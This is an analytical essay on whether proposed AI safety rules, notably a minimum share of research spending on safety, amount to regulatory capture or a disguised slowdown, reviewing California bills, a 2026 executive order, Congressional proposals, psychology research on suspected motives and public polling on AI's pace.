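David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, made the best-known accusation that AI companies promote safety rules to protect themselves from competition. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Clark had written that AI systems are more like something grown than something made, and that developers don't fully understand them. Sacks thought that predictions of disaster had failed and that AI was improving gradually in a healthy, competitive market. If he was right, there had to be another explanation for the fear of AI, and commercial advantage was a possible one.

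Albergotti, who reported the accusation, didn't accept it. He called it a convenient line for accelerationists in the White House and some of Anthropic's competitors, and judged from long experience of corporate spin that Clark and Amodei "aren't faking it". That is one journalist's impression, but later events support it a little. In spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved unusually good at finding ways to break into software, the administration began to consider the kind of pre-release review that its own officials had mocked. Platformer, whose writer discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, described the new mood as close to "a mild panic". Officials with strong political reasons to dismiss the warnings had come to share at least the one about cyberattacks.

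Sacks later made a different accusation, saying in September 2026 that Amodei shouldn't be in charge of Anthropic if he sincerely thinks advanced AI might wipe people out. Here Sacks treated the belief as sincere, at least for the sake of argument, and accused Amodei of acting against it. Shapira makes nearly the same complaint, although Shapira wants AI companies to stop and Sacks wants them to go faster.

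Amodei's November proposals revived the charge that safety rules protect established AI companies from competition, mainly because they included a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model can help to build the next one. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the AI video startup Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He said it spent pages on controlling AI and none on controlling the officials who would hold a kill switch over it. He also argued that rules designed for companies with armies of lawyers would let those companies write the rules and shut out competitors. Tech Trenches argued that a company trying to reach the frontier would face the same testing, evaluators and waiting periods as Anthropic with a fraction of the money.

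Some of these critics contradict one another about whether Anthropic was ahead or behind. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, written after the September essay, Karpf (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit in two consecutive quarters and was beating OpenAI. In November, an anonymous X post reprinted by Freedom Bunker claimed the opposite, that Anthropic had fallen behind schedule and wanted a law forcing its competitors to wait for it. Both stories are plausible, but critics who can infer the same motive whether the company is ahead or behind have not tested that motive against either position.

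This suspicion can be tested because the proposals would affect leaders and followers differently. If the legal wait worked like Anthropic's own 14-day rule, which starts when a new model advances the frontier, it would bind whichever company was in front and give the rest time to catch up. A spending floor set at the same percentage for every covered company would delay them all by roughly the same number of days and leave their order unchanged, which would help the leader slightly and laggards not at all.

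Max von Thun, who directs the European arm of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, is more measured. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, he says that many of the companies' views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that the companies are also commercially vulnerable because they lack large advantages that rivals can't copy. The same article cites a September estimate by Mozilla that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were only a little over four months behind the best closed American ones. Kristy Loke, who studies Chinese AI governance at King's College London, calls the timing of the appeals for pacing "very suspicious", since cheap Chinese models are now undercutting American companies. She too thinks the companies have real safety concerns along with "some commercial anxiety".

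That mixture fits the evidence better than Sacks's theory does, and it doesn't require knowing what executives privately intend. It also leads to a different remedy. Von Thun warns against letting companies form a "safety cartel" and wants more public regulation, along the lines of the European Union's AI Act, which requires developers of the riskiest general models to test them and report serious incidents. Karpf also doubts that the industry should regulate itself. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta responded to the September essay by telling developers to police themselves without a cartel or anyone's permission. They all distrust an arrangement among the leading companies, but only Zuckerberg concludes that each company should be left to police itself. For von Thun, rivals shouldn't agree on a spending floor among themselves, but a floor set by a legislature and enforced by an independent body would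 at least take the decision away from them.

### What do the companies say in reply?

In September, Amodei wrote that Anthropic had long argued for careful regulation "even when this gets us accused of hype, 'doomerism', or regulatory capture", and that it had tried to put caution ahead of profit. In November he added that the company had given up revenue or large parts of its lead many times. His main example is Mythos, which Anthropic held back from February to June 2026, likely losing "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

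These are Anthropic's statements about itself. The best support for them is in the prospectus it published before selling shares, where it warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors" and reduce its revenue. A company that expected safety rules to protect it would have little reason to describe its safety work as a risk to its position. But lawyers include almost any risk they can think of in a prospectus, and the warning covers measures Anthropic takes while its rivals are free not to. A rule that also bound its rivals would remove much of that disadvantage.

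Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Supporters can read that as the ordinary solution when no developer wants to slow down alone. Critics can read the same policy as a market leader asking everyone to slow down and keep their current positions.

The content of the legislation is better evidence than anyone's account of their motives. A company seeking protection would want weak rules that overrode stricter state laws and shielded it from lawsuits. Amodei opposed both effects in his November essay, writing that federal rules should be a minimum that states can exceed and that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". Mowshowitz quotes the liability passage with approval.

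Anthropic drafted a bill for Congress that leaked in October. According to Tech Trenches, it would have overridden state rules on disclosing risks, outside evaluation and reporting incidents, and critics said this would cancel parts of a California law Anthropic had endorsed. An Anthropic policy lead then said the company would revise that language. The draft counts against Anthropic, but it isn't decisive, because companies of every size dislike following fifty sets of state rules, and so do the investors who accuse Anthropic of regulatory capture.

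### Where does the lobbying money go?

Those investors have an organised campaign. McCune writes that Andreessen Horowitz built its policy and political programme to make sure startups can compete with entrenched interests. The firm's founders also back Leading the Future, a super PAC, which is an American political fund that can spend unlimited amounts on elections but cannot give money to candidates. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* reports that the fund campaigns against state AI rules and has pledged $5 million in the race for governor of Florida.

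The fund's other prominent backer is Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, who is spending his own money. His support doesn't fit a simple split between startups and established companies. If the rules protect incumbents, as the charge goes, Brockman should want them and Andreessen, who speaks for the challengers they would crush, should oppose them. Yet both support the same fund. OpenAI itself has asked Congress for mandatory national rules and backed four California bills. The Next Web suggests that Brockman's support for the fund and OpenAI's support for rules are consistent if the question is which state rules to have, not whether to have any.

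The article also makes a good case that OpenAI's proposals would protect large developers from smaller competitors. A rich developer already does everything on the company's list, from outside assessments to incident reports. As federal law, the list would become a "compliance floor that a large company steps over", while a smaller one would have to build a department to meet it. The "floor" here is a minimum set of procedures, not a minimum share of spending.

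Meta and Nvidia have different interests. Meta competes at the frontier, and a spending floor would reduce its capability research as it would any other developer's. Meta has also released open-weight models, and the commentator Ed Dowd complained about the September essay that outside evaluators and common standards would become a burden for open-source rivals. Nvidia sells chips, and a pause or a cap on training would reduce demand for them. A floor would leave developers free to buy as many as they like, and it might even raise Nvidia's sales if developers could afford the extra chips they would need to stay on schedule.

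### Does a percentage protect the leaders?

Regulation usually protects large companies by imposing the same costs on everyone. McCune's example is the Dodd-Frank Act, the American banking law that followed the 2008 financial crisis. He writes that more than a thousand small community banks have closed since it passed, while the biggest banks have grown. American banks had been merging and closing for decades before that, so the count doesn't show that the law was responsible. But if audits and paperwork cost every AI developer $20 million a year, a company with a $10 billion research budget spends 0.2 percent of it on compliance, while a challenger with $100 million spends 20 percent.

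A one-third floor takes a third of both budgets. What differs is how far each company has to move, and how quickly it grows:

| Developer | Safety share before the rule | Growth of compute per year | Delay from a one-third floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Established, more careful | 12% | 5× | 63 days |
| Established, at Anthropic's reported level | 6% | 5× | 78 days |
| Newcomer with no safety research | 0% | 5× | 92 days |
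| Fast-growing newcomer with no safety research | 0% | 10× | 64 days |

A newcomer that has done no safety work loses two to four weeks more than an established company, but if it is growing twice as fast it loses about the same. This protects established companies much less than a fixed cost would. Most proposals would also cover only frontier developers, so the startups that Andreessen Horowitz invests in would be exempt and would gain ground on the leaders until they reached the threshold. They would then face the whole setback at once, just as they became serious competitors.

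An American spending floor also wouldn't protect anyone from Chinese open-weight models, the competition that Loke thinks the companies fear. Mozilla estimates that those models are about four months behind, so a 78-day delay would use up more than half of that lead. A floor would protect American companies from China only if the government also kept out models whose makers couldn't prove that they had met it, which would be a trade barrier presented as a safety measure.

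The cartel version of the charge is stronger. If companies must spend at least a third of their research budgets on safety, every two dollars of capability research require one dollar of safety research, which works like a 50 percent surcharge on capability research. If all the leading companies pay it, each has less reason to outspend the others, and companies tired of the race might welcome that. But the extra dollar goes to safety research. A company could keep the money, as a cartel member would, only by cutting its whole research budget and trusting its rivals to do the same.

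A floor would still bring some fixed costs, since each company would have to track its chips and pay for audits. But the definition of safety research could give established companies a larger advantage. Suppose the rule sets a 10 percent floor and counts automatic monitors as safety research. Dean and Larsen's company already complies because it runs monitors that watch its customers for misuse. A newcomer with identical research but no customers has nothing to monitor, so its share is 6 percent and it has to give up about 10 days' worth of capability research.

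Leaving monitors out of the count would fix this. Both companies would then be at 6 percent and lose the same 10 days, which is fairer to the newcomer but slows the industry more. Critics who say the rule both protects the leaders and slows the industry would have to decide which worries them more, because in this case fixing the first problem makes the second worse.

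## How have lawmakers treated safety proposals that were labelled as slowdowns?

No legislature is known to have voted on a minimum for safety research spending, so nobody knows how lawmakers would respond to the charge that such a rule is a hidden pause. But since 2024 American officials have heard similar charges against rules on testing, disclosure, liability and the power to shut models down, none of which set a minimum share of spending for safety. So far, the rules that have taken effect let developers decide when to train and release their models, while those that would let officials stop a model have failed or stalled. We would expect this pattern if being called a slowdown makes a proposal fail, but other explanations fit too.

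### California rejected one bill and accepted a milder one

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, covered only very large AI models. The thresholds were a cost of at least $100 million and 10²⁶ operations in training, according to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*. Gluck described staunch resistance from Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, in Lawfare's *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (2024). McCune's complaint that the bill was a backdoor brake on progress dates from 2025, so it is evidence of how one investor's firm saw the bill, but not of what persuaded the governor to veto it.

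Governor Gavin Newsom, a Democrat like Wiener, vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Office of the Governor of California, 2024), he objected mainly to the thresholds. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned speed in one clause, quoted by The Hill, about "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement in favor of the public good". He also wrote that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, and he did not call the bill a disguised pause.

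Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their recommendations in June 2025. Wiener's next bill, SB 53, put them into law in a milder form. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an official analysis from July of that year, sets out what both bills contained:

| | SB 1047 | SB 53, with the committee's July 2025 amendments |
|---|---|---|
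| Safety protocol | Write and follow one before training starts | Write, follow and publish one, with no set standard for its contents |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of catastrophe is unreasonable | Release allowed, but the developer must publish its reasons |
| Shutting a model down | Developer must be able to do it | Developer must say whether it can |
| Outside audits | Part of the safeguards required before release | Yearly from 2030, to check that developers follow their own protocols |
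| Oversight | A new state board | The attorney general |

SB 53 changed again before Newsom signed it later in 2025, but the July version shows that his stated objection to SB 1047, that it left out smaller models, can't be the whole explanation for the veto. SB 53 still applied only to developers that had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the committee narrowed it further by adding a minimum annual revenue of $100 million. To address his concern about smaller models, the bill required the attorney general to tell the legislature if less well-funded developers began to pose a substantial risk. The July version didn't include the duties in SB 1047 that could have delayed a model, and it let a developer publish its safety report on the same day it released the model.

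SB 53 also faced opposition from two industry groups, the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress. The California Chamber of Commerce and several technology trade associations said they would oppose it unless the legislature amended it. The committee wrote that critics of AI safety argued that premature safeguards "could stifle innovation". The state Senate had nonetheless passed the bill 37 to 0. Critics made a similar complaint about both bills, but Newsom signed only SB 53, which did less. It probably also helped that SB 53 carried out the recommendations of his own working group.

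In 2026 Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican, proposed a similar bill, HB 286, which would have made large developers publish safety plans and report incidents to the state within 15 days, and would have let whistleblowers sue. On 12 February a White House office wrote to the majority leader of the state Senate that it was "categorically opposed to Utah HB 286" and viewed it as "unfixable". The quoted part of the letter doesn't mention speed. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill had cleared a House committee without dissent, and that it then died in the Senate. The bill's requirements were close to those that California had accepted a few months earlier, so a bill's fate must depend on more than what it requires.

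### Why did a voluntary review look like a brake?

In May 2026 the White House prepared an executive order that would let AI companies volunteer their most advanced models for security testing up to 90 days before release. Anthropic's Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking, prompted the order. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated support. President Trump invited technology executives to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then cancelled it that morning while some of them were still travelling to Washington.

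According to press accounts, David Sacks, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had all telephoned Trump. Sacks had left his White House post in March but still attended briefings on the executive order, and earlier that week he had reportedly said he would not oppose it. Kahn relays a Politico story that Sacks told Trump voluntary vetting would act as a licensing system in practice and slow the release of new models, and that a future administration could easily make it compulsory. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) reports that all three callers argued that even a voluntary 90-day window would slow American companies relative to Chinese ones. Trump told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to risk that lead.

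Sacks's reported objections closely resemble an argument an accelerationist could make against a spending floor, that the rule causes delay now and a later government can tighten it. Lennett (2026) writes in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* that Sacks reportedly dismissed the draft order as "just something doomers wanted", which is roughly the accusation that it had a hidden purpose, though the draft came out of weeks of negotiation among government departments. Musk and Zuckerberg also ran companies that competed with the two that supported the order, so at least some of the opposition may have been commercial.

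Trump signed the order on 2 June, twelve days after he had shelved it. Lennett compared the two texts and found that the only change to the review scheme was a shorter window, cut from 90 days to 30. According to Tech Times, industry executives had wanted about two weeks, while national security officials had wanted the full 90 days. A source told Axios that Sacks also secured the clause that rules out mandatory licensing. But Lennett found the same prohibition in the May draft, so if Sacks was responsible for it, he had secured it before the phone calls, and it hadn't satisfied him.

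The signed text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), is narrower than either side has suggested. It does not restrict training, and it covers only models with advanced hacking abilities, which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using classified tests. The 30 days run before a developer shares the model with "other trusted partners", so they may end well before the public release.

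If a developer used the full window for every model and couldn't do its own testing at the same time, customers would get each model 90 days later under the May draft and 30 days later under the June order. The one-third floor in the standard example would delay capability research by 68 days, and it would be mandatory. Someone who thought a voluntary 90-day wait slowed developers too much would presumably dislike that floor as well.

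Senator Sanders said the signed order was voluntary and "does almost nothing to protect Americans", while Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, wrote of a "continuing fiction of 'voluntarism'" and warned that open-ended orders give officials more ways to exert control. The delay to GPT-5.6 that summer gave Thierer some support, but the government didn't need the order to intervene in this way. Kahn notes press reports that the White House had stopped Anthropic from giving more companies access to Mythos before any order existed.

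### Congress disagrees about more than speed

The most developed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. It would require companies that train the most capable systems to publish information about them, plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to review by independent organisations (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The commerce secretary could also suspend or restrict a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk" (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*).

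That power could stop development outright, so it goes further than a spending floor. The strongest opposition, however, concerns state law. The bill grew out of a 269-page draft that would have blocked states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Saxena reports that Trahan's office said the bill would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal control. A group of 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote to oppose the freeze. Some of the bill's critics are therefore safety advocates who fear it would weaken existing rules.

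On 19 November Trahan's office published an outline of a revised bill that would override only weaker state laws. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version also adds disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help to build their successors. Obernolte, the bill's Republican author, had not signed on to the changes, so the stricter bill may have lost his support.

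Senate negotiators got less far. Republicans John Thune, the majority leader, and Ted Cruz, the Commerce Committee chair, worked with Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a "duty of care", which would legally require AI companies to take reasonable precautions against harm. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reported that the commerce secretary could demand proof of those precautions and send government auditors to test products. The senators also discussed letting the government block the release of unsafe models, a decision companies could challenge in federal court. Reuters couldn't establish what would count as "reasonable".

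Thune answered the charge of a slowdown in advance, telling reporters on 14 September that Congress could put guardrails around the gravest threats "without in any way harming our ability to stay ahead in the AI race". That is a strong promise for a measure that might block a model's release. Supporters of a one-third spending floor couldn't honestly make the same promise unless the floor also applied in China.

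His assurance didn't produce a deal. Gold (2026) had already reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that the negotiators disagreed about how far the bill should go. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, opposed a light-touch approach and didn't want a weak federal standard to displace state laws, according to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026). The talks had stalled by the end of September. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that Cruz said he was frustrated and that any committee vote would have to wait until after the November elections.

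Some lawmakers of both parties have openly proposed giving the government power to slow AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown of the most powerful systems after a serious incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports penalties of up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. Lieu called it "a common sense idea" that Congress could pass before the end of the year.

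The bill's definitions would make it weaker than its name suggests. It leaves out incidents that happen during structured testing, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began inside a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. The bill was still in committee at the end of November, as was the FRONTIER Act.

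### What did Trump accept instead?

After Amodei's September essay, Republican leaders had to say what they thought about slowing AI. House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters that companies could police themselves: "If they want to slow it down, they should." But he said "we cannot have a moratorium on the development of AI", because America would lose its edge to China. Most of the bills before Congress did not propose a moratorium. Sanders and Casar had announced a ban that included a temporary pause, but the FRONTIER Act would let the government stop a company only in an emergency. Johnson treated government oversight and a moratorium as nearly the same thing, which is how an argument against a pause can be used against a testing rule.

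He also leaves out the prisoner's dilemma that led companies to ask for help, which a developer still faces even if it is allowed to slow down.

Trump went further on 14 September, calling the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax" and writing that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He said the government already had tremendous criminal and regulatory power over the companies, which Reuters took as a sign that he wouldn't sign a bill with new rules. According to WLRN, he also asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that, if strongly implemented, would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both Trump and Sacks find the companies' request for rules suspicious, but they disagree about what the rules would do. Sacks thinks they would protect the companies, while Trump suggested that strong rules would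 ruin them.

Fifteen days later, Trump published the White House accord, whose four voluntary commitments include independent outside assessments. The FRONTIER Act would make outside review mandatory. Trump therefore accepted something similar to part of a bill he probably wouldn't have signed, but only as a voluntary commitment. WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms*, an Associated Press report, notes that the accord left future regulation possible and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing".

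### What could the new Congress pass?

The November elections changed the balance of votes in Congress, though perhaps not by enough to pass safety legislation. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. A bill normally needs 60 votes to pass the Senate, so it would need four Republicans even if every Democrat voted for it. Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need 11 Republican senators and 31 Republican representatives.

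Rob Wiblin, who hosts the podcast of the career advice group 80,000 Hours and openly wants to slow the AI race, thinks 60 votes are probably within reach. He expects a veto-proof majority to be very hard to get, or to require rules so weak that they would do little. He thinks whistleblower protection, mandatory incident reports and kill switches might attract such majorities. He also suggests that Congress could require companies to protect their models' weights from Chinese theft before training more powerful models. This would be a conditional pause, since a company that couldn't protect its weights would have to stop training. Wiblin lists it among the measures that already appeal to both parties, because it is about China.

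The restrictions that have moved fastest since the election also concern China: limits on chip exports, which are meant to slow AI development there. Johnson, who had said that a moratorium would make America lose its edge, supported adding the limits to the annual defence bill, as did the Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries. A scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's ties to a suspected Chinese intelligence asset had added to the pressure.

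Lawmakers have no agreed plan on safety rules for American companies. A spokeswoman for the Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, promised comprehensive legislation on the risks "while keeping America at the forefront of innovation", according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Democrats, then, also feel the need to give the kind of assurance Thune gave. Cruz hoped the parties would find common ground on catastrophic risk. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), sees openings for bipartisan bills but thinks divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Trump can veto bills until January 2029.

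### Did the label decide the outcomes?

For each measure, it helps to separate whether it could delay a model from whether anyone complained that it would slow AI, since critics tend to combine the two.

| Measure | Could it hold up a model? | Who complained about speed? | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 | Yes | Investors and developers; Newsom in passing | Newsom vetoed it |
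| SB 53 | No | Critics, who said early safeguards could stifle innovation | Newsom signed it |
| Utah's HB 286 | No | Nobody, in the quoted part of the White House letter | Died in the state Senate |
| May draft order | Up to 90 days, if the developer agreed | Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg | Trump shelved it |
| June order | Up to 30 days, if the developer agreed | Thierer feared wider state control | Trump signed it |
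| FRONTIER Act | Yes, in an emergency | Opponents of safety rules generally, who cite China | In committee |
| Senate duty of care | Possibly, through the courts | Opponents of safety rules generally, who cite China | Talks stalled |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, openly | Its sponsors say it would allow a slowdown | In committee |
| White House accord | No | Nobody prominent | Six companies signed it |

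The measures that could force a company to hold back a model have all failed or are still pending, and those that drew specific complaints about speed were mostly ones that could cause a delay. People tend to call a rule a slowdown when it might cause one, so the effect of the label is hard to separate from the effect of the content. To find out whether the label itself changes how lawmakers treat a proposal, we would need to compare two proposals with the same content and different labels.

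The May and June orders offer the closest comparison. Their review schemes differed only in the length of the window, and the same people were involved within the same two weeks. Both orders allowed a later president to make the scheme compulsory, so the objection that the order would become a licensing system by stealth applied equally to both, but it stopped only the first. This suggests that the length of the delay mattered more than suspicion about where the scheme might lead. Another possibility is that Sacks's allies just needed a concession and would have accepted any visible cut. Criticism of Trump for backing down, including from some of his own supporters, may also have pushed him to sign.

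Cost explains little of how lawmakers treated these proposals, since a voluntary review would cost a company with billions in revenue almost nothing apart from the time. Cost may have mattered more in California, where the committee narrowed SB 53 to spare small startups.

Liability may better explain the veto of SB 1047. The Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported that the state attorney general could have held developers liable if models under their control caused harm or threatened public safety. The Senate's duty of care raises the same issue. But Trump shelved the May draft even though it imposed no liability.

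The dispute over pre-emption, or whether federal law should override state law, explains much of the deadlock in Congress, but not the veto in California or the change to the order. Party control doesn't consistently explain the outcomes either, because a Democratic governor vetoed a Democrat's bill and a Republican White House opposed a Republican's. It may matter more from January, when each party will control one branch.

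Unlike the other explanations, competition with China is the main reason critics give for thinking a slowdown is bad. Johnson, Trump and the callers in May all relied on it. Representative Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat who wants safety rules, told Saxena that it is the argument he hears against them. Johnson's support for chip restrictions is consistent with this, since he opposes a measure that he thinks would slow American companies and backs one that would slow Chinese ones. A rule's opponents therefore probably gain more from showing that it would help China than from showing that its authors are hiding something.

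Most of the outcomes in the table's nine rows depend partly on the views of two men, so the table reflects very few independent decisions. Newsom decided both California cases. Trump decided on the orders and the accord, his White House opposed the Utah bill, and the threat of his veto affects everything in Congress. All the cases are American, and all were noticed by journalists, so they probably overrepresent contested bills. The reports of what Sacks and the others told Trump come from unnamed sources, and neither Trump nor Newsom had to give his real reasons. The evidence can't show how a proposal would have fared without the label, and a single new law or veto in 2027 could change the pattern.

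A floor would face only some of these obstacles. It creates no liability for accidents, and a federal floor would raise the question of pre-emption only if Congress also stopped states from setting higher ones. The China argument would apply in full. Officials could also bargain over the size of a floor, as they could over the length of the review window, which they cut by two thirds between May and June. If they cut a one-third floor by the same proportion, it would fall to about 11 percent, and a developer that starts at Anthropic's 6 percent would lose about 13 days instead of 78.

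## Does suspicion of hidden motives reduce trust and support?

Psychologists have found that people judge a persuader differently once they suspect a motive, and that people sometimes doubt a problem because they dislike the proposed solution. That research was about salespeople, climate change and crime, not AI, and none of the polls below asked about a minimum spending rule for safety research. But the polls suggest that most Americans would like AI to slow down, so supporters of such a rule may lose few voters by seeming to want a slowdown. They probably lose more support among the officials who would have to pass it.

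### Two ways suspicion could hurt a floor

Suspicion of hidden motives could make people trust a speaker less. Suppose a safety researcher tells a senator that her field is short of chips. He starts out thinking there is an even chance of a shortage, and he trusts her to be right nine times out of ten, so he should now be 90 percent sure. If he thinks she wants to slow AI and would claim a shortage whether or not there was one, he should ignore her testimony and stay at 50 percent. If he thinks she is equally likely to be either kind of witness, he should be about 63 percent sure. His suspicion removes most of the support her testimony would have given a spending floor, though it isn't evidence against one.

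Suspicion could also make people fear that the required percentage will rise later. Another senator may believe everything the researcher says and still vote no for that reason. At fivefold growth, a rise from 5 to 25 percent delays a developer by 54 days, and a further rise to 50 percent adds another 92. If he sees an even chance of that further rise, he should expect the 25 percent floor to lead to a delay of 100 days on average.

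Suppose she says openly that she wants AI to slow down. If the senator who doubted her mainly resented the concealment, her candour should help. If he thought that anyone who wants a slowdown would say whatever would bring one about, she has confirmed his suspicion. The senator who feared that the floor would lead to a slowdown should oppose it more firmly, because he now knows she hopes it will. But a senator who wants slower AI himself should like the floor more. The effect of her admission therefore depends heavily on how many of her listeners want a slowdown.

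### Experiments on salespeople, climate and crime

*Consumers' Use of Persuasion Knowledge* (Campbell and Kirmani, 2000) examines how people judge someone trying to influence them, such as a salesperson. Shoppers know a good deal about sales tactics but don't always use that knowledge. Campbell and Kirmani proposed that shoppers use it when they infer a motive behind the salesperson's behaviour, for instance that he is praising a coat to sell it, and that this inference changes their view of him. Whether they infer a motive depends on how readily one comes to mind and how much mental capacity they have to spare.

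If politics works the same way, the phrase "backdoor pause" could do damage by suggesting a motive to people who would not have thought of one. Most voters give AI policy little attention, so they would consider a supporter's motives mainly when a critic raised them. Lobbyists and congressional staff already ask who gains from a bill as part of their jobs. This extrapolates from shopping to politics, but it is one reason to expect suspicion to matter more among officials than among voters.

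Thinking about motives doesn't always reduce trust. *Beyond Skepticism* (Isaac and Grayson, 2017) describes four studies in which people's knowledge of persuasion tactics could make them find a persuader more credible. In a later paper, Isaac and Grayson argue that researchers have often prompted this knowledge with sceptical material, which biases participants towards suspicion, although people also know of tactics they trust. Stating one's own interest at the start might be such a tactic. If so, a supporter of the rules who admits wanting a slowdown could gain credibility.

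*Solution Aversion* (Troy Campbell and Kay, 2014) reports four studies of how people judge a problem when they dislike the proposed cure. Three of them, which used both correlations and experiments, suggested that Republicans doubt environmental science partly because the most popular remedies conflict with their values. The fourth found the same tendency among liberals on crime. According to an opinion column in the Bangor Daily News (2014), liberals worried much more about violent intruders when told that gun control would reduce the violence than when told it would increase it. In Duke Today's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), Campbell explained that "the cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem".

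Applied to AI, this means that people who hate the idea of a slowdown may come to think AI is less dangerous when a slowdown is the proposed remedy. Trump rejects both the slowdown and the danger, which fits this pattern but is equally consistent with him seeing no danger and therefore no reason to slow down. An experiment that changes only the proposed remedy can distinguish these explanations, but observing politicians can't. The bias should also affect people who already want to rein in technology companies, who may find warnings about AI easier to believe.

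People can show solution aversion even when no one hides a motive, because they react to the remedy they think is on offer, whoever proposes it. A critic who persuades people that a spending floor is really a pause may therefore weaken their belief in the danger as well as their support for the floor. Campbell and Kay measured doubt about a problem, though, and a voter with slight doubts can still support a cheap rule against it.

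### How many Americans want AI to slow down?

Pollsters have asked this in several ways, most simply by asking whether AI is moving too fast. The Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan research group, asked that question in February (*Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly*, 2026), and YouGov (2026) asked it for The Economist around the end of May. The Associated Press and the research organisation NORC asked it in September, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) presented the same poll for NORC.

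Other pollsters made people choose between speed and something else. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports a poll that Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with technological competition between countries. *Americans to business* (2025) describes a survey that Axios ran with Harris. Reuters and Ipsos asked outright whether slowing AI would be good or bad (The Straits Times, *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*).

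| Poll of US adults | Question | Too fast, or prefers slower | Too slow, or prefers faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, February 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% | 2% |
| YouGov for The Economist, May to June 2026 | How fast is AI advancing? | 65% | 1% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | How fast is AI developing? | 64% | 8% |
| Reuters/Ipsos, September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% | 13% |
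| Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project | Keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or go as fast as possible even with fewer rules? | 80% | 9% |
| Axios and Harris, 2025 | Should companies go slowly and get AI right, or go quickly and make mistakes? | 77% | 23% |

None of these sponsors campaigns for slower AI, and the Special Competitive Studies Project, if anything, has the opposite concern, which makes the 80 percent more credible. But Gallup let people choose only between maintaining rules and reducing them, with no option to add more, and didn't ask which rules they had in mind. A safety research floor would be a new rule, so the poll doesn't show that the four in five Americans who accept slower AI for the sake of safety rules would also accept a floor.

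Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a better guide to public support for new rules. The progressive polling project found in October that 66 percent wanted more regulation of AI, up six points since December 2025, and 12 percent wanted less.

The pollsters also didn't say how long the delay would be. "More slowly" could mean the 68 days that a one-third floor adds in the standard example, or ten years. Someone who would accept years of delay would presumably accept 68 days, but some respondents who told Gallup they would accept slower development may have imagined only a few weeks.

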